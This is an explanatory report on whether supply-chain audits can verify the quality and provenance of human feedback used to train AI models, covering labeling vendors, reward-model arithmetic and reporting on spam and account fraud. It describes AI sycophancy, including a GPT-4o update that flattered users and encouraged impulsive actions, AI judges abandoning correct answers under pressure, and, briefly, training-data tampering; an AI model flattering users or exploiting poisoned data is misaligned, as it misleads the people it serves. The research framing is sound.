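# Can supply chain auditing verify the quality and provenance of AI training feedback?

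## What would an audit of human feedback check?

Human feedback consists of judgments, corrections and example answers that people produce for an AI model to learn from. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use it to shape how a model behaves, including how much it explains, when it refuses, and what it does when the helpful answer and the harmless one differ. They buy much of this feedback from data-labeling vendors, which recruit people (annotators) to produce it. Supply chain auditing comes from manufacturing, where clothing brands that own no factories have for decades relied on inspectors to find out what happens at their suppliers. An AI developer is in much the same position, because it cannot watch the work it buys from a labeling vendor.

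### How a judgment becomes training

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. This makes it fluent but not very useful, so developers then train it on the work of human annotators. Some annotators write example answers for the model to imitate. Others make preference comparisons, in which they read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The Reuters Institute, in *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, compares the job to an editor's because it involves judging how clear, accurate and well organized a text is.

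The best-documented case is still InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five AI companies have published about their training, reports that OpenAI hired 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI, and screened them partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers. For each request, an annotator scored four to nine answers from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for problems such as harmful advice, and then ranked the answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so it could yield up to 36 comparisons after OpenAI discarded ties.

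The comparisons go into a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers the way the annotators would. Developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score *r*, and the gap between two scores gives the probability that an annotator prefers one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, it predicts that annotators will choose each half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A scores 3 points higher, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model to produce higher-scoring answers,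 with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Some developers skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the comparisons. With either method, careless or false comparisons affect the main model, and the annotators never see most of the answers that their judgments influence.

### Who sells it

Forty people provided the human feedback for InstructGPT. Supplying such feedback is now an industry with a handful of large firms. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing as recruiters of bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors for AI training, and Handshake AI is now another. The large developers also employ full-time annotators, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025). The Claude 4 documentation quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists data from consenting users as well as from labeling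 services and paid contractors.

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, and paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarized for Chinese readers in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion in November 2026. Among Mercor's rivals, Surge AI had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, and Meta's 2025 investment in Scale AI valued that company at more than $29 billion, according to *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). The same article puts Chinese developers' core budget for advanced training data at between one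 and two billion yuan. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs also spend about $500 million a year with American labeling firms.

A dependable total for the whole market is harder to find. Doubling Mercor's half-year figure and adding Surge's 2024 revenue gives about $2.4 billion a year, though the two figures cover different periods. That sum includes only two vendors, so the full total must be higher, possibly much higher.

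An auditor who wanted to know who made a given batch of feedback would first have to establish how many people could have made it, and published headcounts are little help. In February, Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) put the number of people Mercor pays by the hour at around 30,000. In November, Foody of Mercor wrote of "more than five million experts in our network" who get paid to train models. Growth over nine months is unlikely to explain the gap. Most likely the larger figure includes everyone who ever signed up, while the smaller includes only people at work. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates, according to a magazine passage reproduced by the research blog beSpacific, but it is unclear whether that number includes everyone who signed up or only people at work.

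### One comparison, followed down the chain

Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes Marlin, a project the vendor Snorkel ran to improve Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Freelancers with a background in software engineering compared code from two models and chose the version they preferred under Snorkel's guidelines. Each task took about an hour. Snorkel's approval layer then checked the submission and sometimes sent it back.

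The AI developer is at the top of such a chain. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, as quoted by Chalkidis, the vendors are "responsible for engaging and managing data workers". The developer therefore deals with the vendor. It sees the finished comparisons and whatever records the vendor attaches, but it normally doesn't hire or pay the person who made the choice.

Vendors often recruit annotators through a work platform with a different name. Scale AI used its subsidiary Remotasks, and a 2023 investigation by The Verge found that annotators in Kenya did not know the two were connected; neither company's website mentioned the other. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* recounts this and adds that observers suspect Surge AI of being behind the platforms Taskup.ai and DataAnnotation.tech in the same way. Some chains have several layers of subcontractors, and a developer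 at the top would see only one supplier. 虎嗅网 describes a 5-million-yuan order in China that passed down such a chain until the price had fallen to between 1.5 and 3 yuan an item.

The platform records when an account logs in, what it submits and how long each task takes, and it may collect more. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of a magazine feature on this work, follows a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya. To work for Mercor, she did a video interview with an AI system, signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. Checks like these connect an account to a name fairly well on the first day. The platform has to infer whether the same person is at the keyboard a month later, and whether that person makes the judgment or asks a chatbot for one.

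Workers also often know little about the client or the model they are working on. Katya's managers referred only to "the client". The Marlin freelancers did not know which versions of the models they were comparing, and annotators on Remotasks worked on projects with code names like "Pillbox Bratwurst". Withholding some of this information can be justified, because an annotator who knows which answer comes from the newer model may favor it. It still makes an audit harder, because no one person knows who did the work, how it was really done and whose model it went into. An auditor would need access at every level to connect these facts.

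### Quality, provenance and working conditions

With that access, an auditor could try to verify the quality of the feedback, its provenance, and the annotators' working conditions. Quality is whether the annotator took care and whether the choice followed the instructions. Provenance covers who produced the item, under what instructions and conditions, and what happened to it afterwards. Working conditions include pay, hours and safety, which labor inspectors traditionally check.

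Quality depends heavily on the instructions annotators received. OpenAI had the InstructGPT annotators put helpfulness first when they labeled training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same choice could be right in one stage and wrong in the other. In a 2022 project that Chalkidis also covers, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers and then pick the *more* harmful of the two. Anyone who received those comparisons without the instructions would mistake the more harmful answer for the better one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries. Meta collected it to learn how people's preferences differ, so disagreement between annotators is part of what it is meant to capture. Other instructions look arbitrary from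 the outside. Under a leaked Surge AI document, which Tom's Guide describes in *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, annotators who worked on Claude could use Harvard's website but not Stanford's. Even a careful reader could not tell from an answer alone that its source broke the rules.

Even careful annotators who follow instructions may have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that survey researchers have observed for sixty years that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion. When they removed the least consistent annotators from existing feedback data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. An audit could confirm that everyone read the guidelines and took their time without addressing this problem.

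Provenance is more complicated now that models produce much of the feedback. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models from public data, people verified a core set of comparisons under a strict protocol, and language models then labeled many more in a similar way. This is legitimate when the developer knows about it. But if a vendor did the same and sold the whole set as human work, it would be misstating the data's provenance to the buyer, even if every label were sensible.

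A vendor can pass a check on provenance, quality or working conditions and fail another. Suppose a developer orders comparisons of medical answers from registered nurses. If one nurse lends their account to a sibling who is a careful paramedic, the judgments may be excellent, but the record of who made them is false. If the nurse does the work in person after a night shift and picks whichever answer is longer, the record is accurate but the quality is poor. Another vendor might treat its annotators well, paying $60 an hour and setting no time limits, but mistakenly give them last month's guidelines, so their comparisons break the buyer's instructions.

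Working conditions can affect the quality of feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists fatigue and interface design among the things that change people's judgments, along with a tendency to mistake longer answers for more helpful ones and fluent wrong answers for right ones. In a survey of 160 American data workers for Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Of those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. These were self-reports to a union project, which may have attracted dissatisfied workers, and nobody compared their labels with a careful second opinion. Still, too little time and training are plausible causes of bad feedback. Katya's second assignment for Mercor, rating chatbot conversations,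 began with an online briefing on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after signing the contract. Katya worked until sleep became unavoidable, and the background check could not show whether fatigue affected the last ratings that night.

### Audits, certificates and quality control

Most checking of feedback today is quality control, the part of production that decides whether to accept the data. Snorkel's reviewers, for example, return weak submissions. According to 虎嗅网, large Chinese developers train a model with and without a vendor's data and drop the vendor if the data didn't help. An audit has a wider purpose. Someone outside the production line compares evidence with a written standard and reports where the supplier falls short, including on matters that no batch of data would reveal. A certificate, such as one for the factory labor standard SA8000, states that a supplier meets a standard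 and is valid for a fixed period. Certifiers rely on audits, but a buyer who sees only the certificate learns much less than the auditor did, and that information starts to go out of date the day the certificate is issued.

Clothing factories are most familiar with the social audit, a private inspection against a code of conduct on labor and safety. Brands typically make it a condition of placing orders. The factory often books and pays the auditing company, though some brands pay. The visit takes roughly one to four days of an auditor's time, depending on how many people work there, and the factory may know the exact date, a window of several weeks, or nothing in advance. Auditors meet the managers, then walk the site and look at fire exits, machine guards, chemical stores, toilets and any dormitories. They check payroll, time records, contracts and proof of age, and they interview a sample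 of workers, alone or in groups. At a closing meeting they present the violations they found, and the factory gets a corrective action plan with deadlines.

The long record of factory auditing mainly covers working conditions, because social auditors leave product checks such as stitching and sizing to other inspectors. The one aspect of provenance they check is unauthorized subcontracting, where a supplier passes work to a third party without the buyer's consent. An audit of human feedback would have to give most of its attention to what social auditors leave out, which is product quality and the rest of provenance. It would also have less evidence to work with. A buyer can test a seam by pulling on it, but a preference comparison is only a single choice between two answers, and a person who clicks at random will pick the better one half the time.

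For one comparison from a project like Marlin, an auditor would want the guidelines in force that day, the reviewer's changes, and the account's identity check, login history and payments. The auditor would also want a back-check, in which a second engineer judges the same two pieces of code without knowing which one the first engineer chose. Payroll records, which in a factory help show whether workers got their overtime pay, could here help show whether the money went to the person who passed the identity check.

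## How much can bad feedback change what a model learns?

Bad feedback does the most damage when many annotators make the same mistake, because of how a reward model learns its scores. The Bradley–Terry formula uses the gap between two responses' scores to give the probability that an annotator picks one over the other, and training works backwards from the annotators' choices to the scores.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual penalty for one comparison as −ln *P*, where ln is the natural logarithm and *P* is the probability that the formula assigns to the answer the annotator chose. The penalty is 0.11 if the reward model gave that answer a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average penalty. When many annotators judge the same pair, the average is smallest if the predicted probability of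 A equals *p*, the share of them who chose A. The score gap is then ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Developers often buy only one judgment per pair, so the reward model learns these shares from many similar pairs.

### Random clicks and shared bias

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and annotators choose between an answer that is honest about the flaws and one that flatters the user. Among careful annotators, 75% prefer the honest answer. If 20% of the workforce clicks at random, the honest answer's share of the votes falls to 70%, with 60 percentage points coming from the careful 80% (0.8 × 75) and 10 from the random clickers (0.2 × 50). If that 20% always picks the flattering answer instead, the share falls to 60%.

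The table also covers a larger biased group and a closer case, where careful annotators split 55 to 45. The numbers in brackets are the honest answer's lead in score.

| Workforce | Clear case | Close case |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone careful | 75% (+1.10) | 55% (+0.20) |
| 20% click at random | 70% (+0.85) | 54% (+0.16) |
| 20% always pick flattery | 60% (+0.41) | 44% (−0.24) |
| 40% always pick flattery | 45% (−0.20) | 33% (−0.71) |

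Random clicking pulls every share toward 50% but never past it, so with plenty of data it doesn't reverse the order of two answers. But in the clear case it shrinks the lead over an even split from 25 points to 20, so a buyer has to pay for at least 50% more comparisons to measure that lead equally well.

Systematic bias has no such floor. If a fraction *f* of the workforce always picks flattery, the honest answer's share is (1 − *f*) × *p*, which drops below one half once *f* exceeds 1 − 1/(2*p*). That threshold is one third of the workforce for the clear case and about 9% for the close case.

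An audit that reported only how many annotators were careless could therefore rank two vendors in the wrong order. In the close case, if half of one vendor's annotators click at random, the honest answer still wins by 52.5 to 47.5. If 10% of another vendor's annotators always choose flattery, the honest answer loses by 49.5 to 50.5, although this vendor has one fifth as many bad annotators. The bias may also affect only some requests. If requests like this one make up 5% of an order, the biased annotators spoil at most 0.5% of all its labels, which is a very good average error rate by ordinary standards. An audit has to identify annotators who err in the same direction and the requests on which they do so.

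The comparisons alone may not reveal whether some annotators are giving bad feedback. If the honest answer wins 60% of the time, a fifth of the workforce could always be picking flattery, or careful annotators could be split 60 to 40. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, cites a proof that when annotators differ in their preferences, pairwise choices cannot identify the hidden groups among them, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. An auditor who knows which annotator made which choice is much better placed to tell these cases apart.

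Annotators who work for the same vendor share its guidelines, schedules and tools, so many things can cause them to make the same errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that strain could be one of these causes. Annotators who have spent weeks reading distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional reassurance. This is still a hypothesis, because the public evidence on strain comes mostly from content moderation and nobody has shown that its effects carry over to preference comparisons.

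Their calculation of how clustering reduces the effective sample size is useful whether or not the hypothesis holds. Suppose 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of any two people in a group. The standard correction from survey statistics divides the sample by 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 annotators give about as much information as 48 independent annotators. The 0.1 is an assumption, since no one has measured the correlation for this kind of work. Clustering makes a bias harder to measure, and buying more labels from the same groups doesn't average the bias away.

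Small errors in the scores can then grow when the reward model trains the main model. In the idealized case, an error of Δ in the score gap between two answers multiplies the odds of one over the other by exp(Δ/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, a fifth of the annotations lean 15 points too far toward one answer. This raises that answer's overall share from 50% to 53% and shifts the score gap by 0.12. If λ is 0.1, the odds go up by a factor of 3.3, so a model that would have written the two answers equally often now writes the favored one 77% of the time.

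### Experiments with wrong labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how random labeling errors affect a reward model. Wu took HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 0% to 50% of the pairs, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of the pairs were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Someone clicking at random gives the wrong label half the time, so halving the gap would take roughly one third of a workforce clicking at random for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger, which agrees with the arithmetic above.

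More worryingly, little of the damage showed. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy, meaning how often it scores the chosen answer higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also had each damaged reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers, then graded the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. With 50% swapped, the picks graded no better than random answers, yet the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady but only apparent improvement.

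It also mattered which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels on the closest pairs, the signal nearly vanished, while the same number of swaps on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. People are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs, so a back-check on easy ones could find few errors even if many close pairs were mislabeled. Researchers have also shown that deliberately tampering with a small amount of training data can change how a model behaves.

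*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) comes closer to testing bias in one direction than Wu's experiment, which changed which pairs were wrong without giving the errors a common direction. It used a small model to combine the scores of several AI judges and predict human ratings. The model still explained more than half of the variation when 30% of the ratings contained random noise, but less than 40% when half of them contained systematic distortions. Because the two contamination rates differ, this is weak evidence that systematic error is worse than random error at the same rate. The case for worrying more about shared bias still rests mainly on the mathematics, which is simple enough to trust.

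It is hard to tell how many labels are wrong in real data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the noise at 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF and 3.6% in HelpSteer, both public datasets, but at 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. If 48% of the labels in a dataset were mistakes, it would contain almost no information, so the higher estimates probably include much honest disagreement.

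Some of it does look like error, though. In a test described in *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model flagged 25% of the human labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a dataset of summaries as suspect, and the researchers reversed every flagged label. Models trained on the altered data improved more than models trained on the original. The 50 people Wu recruited online agreed with the HH-RLHF labels 56% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

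Random error and bias are also harder to separate in people than in a formula. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators in one dataset rated content about 13 points less harmful, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the more consistent half did, so inconsistency went with leniency. One annotator rated a request for ways to defeat a reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and gave a reworded version of the same request 0. Such cases turned up even among annotators who passed attention checks, and neither demographics nor political views predicted who would be inconsistent. A tired or hurried annotator probably takes a shortcut, such as picking the longer or friendlier answer, rather than clicking at random. If many annotators take the same shortcut, their carelessness becomes a shared bias.

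Asking annotators to explain their choices afterwards would not tell an auditor much. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of answers and then justify each choice. Four times per person, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these switches, and the reasons they gave were as long, and took as long to write, as their reasons for choices they had actually made. An auditor can ask a factory worker whether the fire door was locked last week, but an annotator asked about a past choice may sincerely defend a judgment they never made.

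### Learning to flatter

The best-studied shared bias is a preference for agreement. It leads to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them.

A public example came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favor agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI released the update after automated tests looked good and trial users liked the model, although some expert testers felt that something was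 slightly off.

The clicks came from ordinary users, so auditing a labeling vendor would not have revealed the problem. But the episode shows that feedback with a modest shared bias can change a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the developer's own tests can fail to detect the change.

Paid annotators may lean the same way. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when annotators' preferences would make a model more sycophantic. For each request containing a false belief, their calculation pairs each agreeing answer with each correcting one and converts the share of annotators who prefer the agreeing answer, *p*, into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the average of these log-odds is above zero, the reward model favors agreement, and mildly training a model to score well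 on it makes agreement more common.

Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairings and reject it by 98 to 2 in the tenth. In log-odds, the nine contribute a total of +3.65 and the tenth −3.89, so the reward model slightly favors correction, whereas counting majorities would favor agreement. Emphatic rejections of a flattering falsehood therefore carry great weight, and biased annotators can sharply reduce that weight. If a fifth of the workforce always chose agreement, the 98% would fall to 78% and the tenth pairing's contribution would shrink by about two-thirds, to −1.29.

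Shapira and colleagues then looked for this tilt in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the others. Training can only strengthen behavior that the model already shows, so a model that is confident in the correct answer and almost never endorses the mistake has little sycophancy to amplify.

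This experiment measured reward models but did not establish what their annotators had wanted. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Meta, examined human choices directly. It used an AI grader to score how far each answer agreed with the user in three public datasets. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, Meta's five-country dataset. In all three, the most common result was a tie between the two answers' scores.

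Much of that preference was also harmless, since annotators often favored agreement when the user was right. The worrying part was concentrated in certain datasets and kinds of conversation. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators disfavored it by 2.3 points. When more was at stake for the user, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

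Whether feedback favors flattery depends on who judges the answers and what the buyer asks them to do, so it is too strong to say that annotators like flattery and models learn it from them. An average over a whole dataset would hide the 23-point gap, so an auditor looking for sycophancy would have to examine separately the requests in which the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, because people who share the user's misconception will favor the answer that repeats it. This is untested, but a vendor could easily record whether the same person did both.

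Other traits also vary by source. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) shows that annotators rewarded politeness in two of three datasets but hardly did in the third, a general arena dataset. The arena annotators also showed almost no preference for less harmful answers. A developer that switched feedback sources without noticing such differences would change what it was teaching its model.

### Do developers still need people's judgments?

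Bad human feedback may matter less each year, because developers increasingly let AI models compare the answers, guided by written principles, and train on tasks that a computer can check, such as a mathematical proof or a program that must pass its tests. This is largely true for tasks a computer can check. Fatigue and flattery don't affect a proof checker, and if it rewards the wrong thing, the fault lies in how someone specified it.

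AI feedback only partly avoids this problem. It removes some human biases, and Shapira and colleagues count their results as evidence in its favor. But a single AI judge is the extreme case of a clustered workforce, because any bias it has affects every label it produces. The team at Meta tested this by having an AI judge turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria. After 1,000 training steps, a small model trained on criteria that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that played them down. The team chose values likely to cause trouble, so the result shows that the mechanism exists but gives little idea of its usual size.

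Wu tested fifteen AI models as judges. When Wu calmly told them they had chosen the answer they had rejected, nine almost always noticed. When Wu instead pushed them to abandon their choice, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. Human annotators who secretly hand their work to the same chatbot would bring these shared weaknesses into data sold as human judgment.

Anthropic's recent documents still describe people taking part in training. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. The card for the later Claude Opus 5 still has a section on crowd workers, and Anthropic's notice on model training describes human reviewers evaluating several answers to the same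 prompt.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data beside instruction-tuning and reinforcement-learning data, and Google (2026) uses the same wording in its European Union summary of Gemini's training data. Neither passage identifies who expressed the preferences. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* rates the company's methods of acquiring data as "Not disclosed". OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, now a year and a half old, describes training on ideal answers written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including one for whether users liked the answers.

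Marlin, the Snorkel project to improve Claude Code, drew on about 1,000 software engineers, Business Insider reported, and two of them said they earned $280 a task. Tests can't establish whether a colleague would want to maintain a program, and apparently that judgment is still worth paying for, even in the field where automatic checks should have replaced people first because a computer can run the code. Ghafouri and colleagues also consider the objection that automatic checks will replace human comparisons. They accept that comparisons may become less central but point out that safety training, personalization and evaluation still depend on them. No program can check the answer in those areas, and careful annotators are most likely to split 55 to 45 there.

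Human feedback may well be a shrinking share of all training signals, while each piece has more influence on what a model learns. In Skywork-Reward-V2, for example, a mistake shared across the human-verified comparisons could spread to the AI-made labels on data that no annotator saw. Similarly, if a developer uses human judgments to decide whether an AI judge is good enough, a bias in those judgments affects which AI judge the developer keeps.

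Developers don't publish how much weight human comparisons carry relative to other training signals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, adds that outsiders cannot measure whether a finished model behaves as the instructions given to annotators specified, because developers keep this work private. Even an auditor who proved that a vendor's annotators shared a bias would need the developer's training records to find out how much the bias had changed the model.

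## What has gone wrong at data-labeling vendors?

Developers keep their training records private, so most of what outsiders know about careless or dishonest feedback comes from journalists, who have obtained internal documents, interviewed annotators and gone undercover. The vendors dispute parts of this reporting, and hardly anyone outside the companies has seen the feedback itself.

### Spam on a Google project

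Scale AI's Bulba Experts program was supposed to have specialists train Google's AI systems. In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. published Sam Blum's investigation of the program, based on internal documents and interviews with former workers. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* recounts Inc.'s main finding, that contributors flooded the program with spam between March 2023 and April 2024.

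Scale's documents described the spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Gibberish is easy to spot, but it takes a reviewer who knows chemistry to catch a fluent but wrong chemistry answer. An explanation written by a chatbot may even be correct, but it isn't the expert's reasoning that the customer ordered.

A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, told Inc. that clients required certain degrees for some projects but that nobody verified them. There were also too few people to track down spammers. The manager recalled that Scale's allocations team once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team, and that these spammers then spammed every task. Other former contractors said that many spammers still got paid, and that some of those Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

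Scale did try to stop them. It advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect chatbot text, and called in memos for keeping out or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Excluding a whole country removes careful annotators along with careless ones, and it doesn't stop anyone who can fake their location.

The company's records were not secure either. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes 85 documents that Business Insider found open to anyone with the link, including files titled "Good and Bad Folks" and "move all cheating taskers". At least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google projects, and outsiders could edit some of the files. Even if nobody tampered with them, an auditor could not rely on them alone to determine which instructions annotators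 had followed on a given day.

Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". His reply is mainly about what Scale delivered, and it implies that at least some people submitted spam. Whether the safeguards were good enough depends on how much spam came in and how much of it reviewers caught. Suppose 30% of submissions were spam. If reviewers caught 90% of it and removed nothing else, about 4% of the delivered data would still be spam. If they caught 60%, about 15% would be. Landymore reports neither number for Bulba Experts.

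In a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), Inc. wrote only that the episode "raises the question" of whether workers without the required credentials had muddied Google's data. A spam filter would not settle that question, since an unqualified person can write a plausible answer that no filter would flag. Landymore speculates that the spam might help explain the errors in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, but offers no evidence of a connection.

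### Accounts for sale

People who are banned from a platform, or who live in a country it excludes, can still work through someone else's account. Some also do so for higher pay. Scale AI's Outlier, a sister platform of Remotasks, sets its rates by country, so working through an account registered in Spain or Canada pays much more than working through one registered in India.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation by a nonprofit that studies automated systems, tested this market from both sides. Its reporters, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members under the name Bartolome, with a Spanish phone number. A man with a Kenyan number, "Felix", wanted to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. Felix connected through a residential proxy, which routes traffic through an ordinary household's internet address and is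 harder to detect than a VPN. Outlier's system sent a text message to the Spanish phone and asked for a photo ID. The reporters stopped there, so they don't know whether the account would have passed. Felix claimed to prepare ten such accounts for work every day.

Bartolome also tried to buy an account. A seller asked $70 for one that supposedly paid $35 an hour, then another $30 for a "fraud extension", then $50 more. The reporters paid the first $100 and got nothing. If the account had been real, a buyer could have earned back the $100 in about three hours, so a ban would have been a small loss. But the seller may never have had an account, and some of the advertisements that make this market look large are probably similar scams.

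In another test, the reporters posed as a Romanian account owner, "Tudor", and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who would do the work. A man in India instead offered access to an Indian account for $25. Six people from Kenya wanted to talk about the job. One, "Victor", said the owner of a Canadian account already paid him 50%. Another showed images of work on an Italian account, with dates, project names and the proxy's address. A third said he managed a team of annotators and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. They all wanted Tudor's business, so they had reason to exaggerate. The range of 40% to 50% for the worker's share is based only on the reporters' own offer and Victor's claim.

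Other evidence makes it unlikely that they invented the whole trade. Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real or fake annotator accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters contacted it. The investigation also cites internal documents showing that Scale had fought duplicate accounts, fraudulent accounts and VPN misuse for years.

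Nigeria had a similar episode in 2026. Ukoh (2026), in *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle*, writes that Nigerians had worked quietly on Outlier for months by disguising their location. Then TikTok creators published step-by-step guides, thousands of new accounts appeared, and Outlier responded with strict government ID checks that locked out both newcomers and veterans. The piece is a short opinion column, so "thousands" is a rough figure at best. If the sequence of events is right, Outlier missed or tolerated the earlier users for months and acted when many more arrived.

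AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. The company didn't answer directly. It said that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting, and that it monitors behavior for signs of fraud and deactivates accounts as necessary. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany told the reporters that the company had begun banning many more people.

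None of this shows that the borrowed accounts produced bad judgments. When Tudor asked Victor how he got around the restrictions, he said that quality was what mattered, because poor work gets accounts suspended. He was advertising himself, but his reasoning is sound. A platform that suspends accounts for poor work gives anyone using a borrowed one a strong motive to be careful, so its quality control may leave the most competent impostors in place.

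The damage to provenance is clearer. Victor's choices on the Canadian account would be recorded as a Canadian's. In a dataset like Meta's five-country collection, that would be an error even if he had thought hard about every answer. If one team runs 40 accounts, the same person may also judge an item under two names. The two judgments will probably match, which raises inter-annotator agreement (the rate at which annotators give the same answer on the same item) without adding a second opinion.

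### Chatbots and a saboteur

A correctly identified annotator can also use a chatbot to do the work. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that annotators in private WhatsApp groups share tips on doing this, using proxies, and keeping spare accounts in case of suspension.

The most recent evidence comes from projects for OpenAI. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published in September by the technology site 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. According to one document, such projects can include more than ten thousand people. On one of these projects, Project Lily, contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rated the answers, partly on whether they were too sycophantic.

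Two of the three contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. A contractor who admitted using AI when they needed "a little boost" showed Cox what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. All three spoke anonymously.

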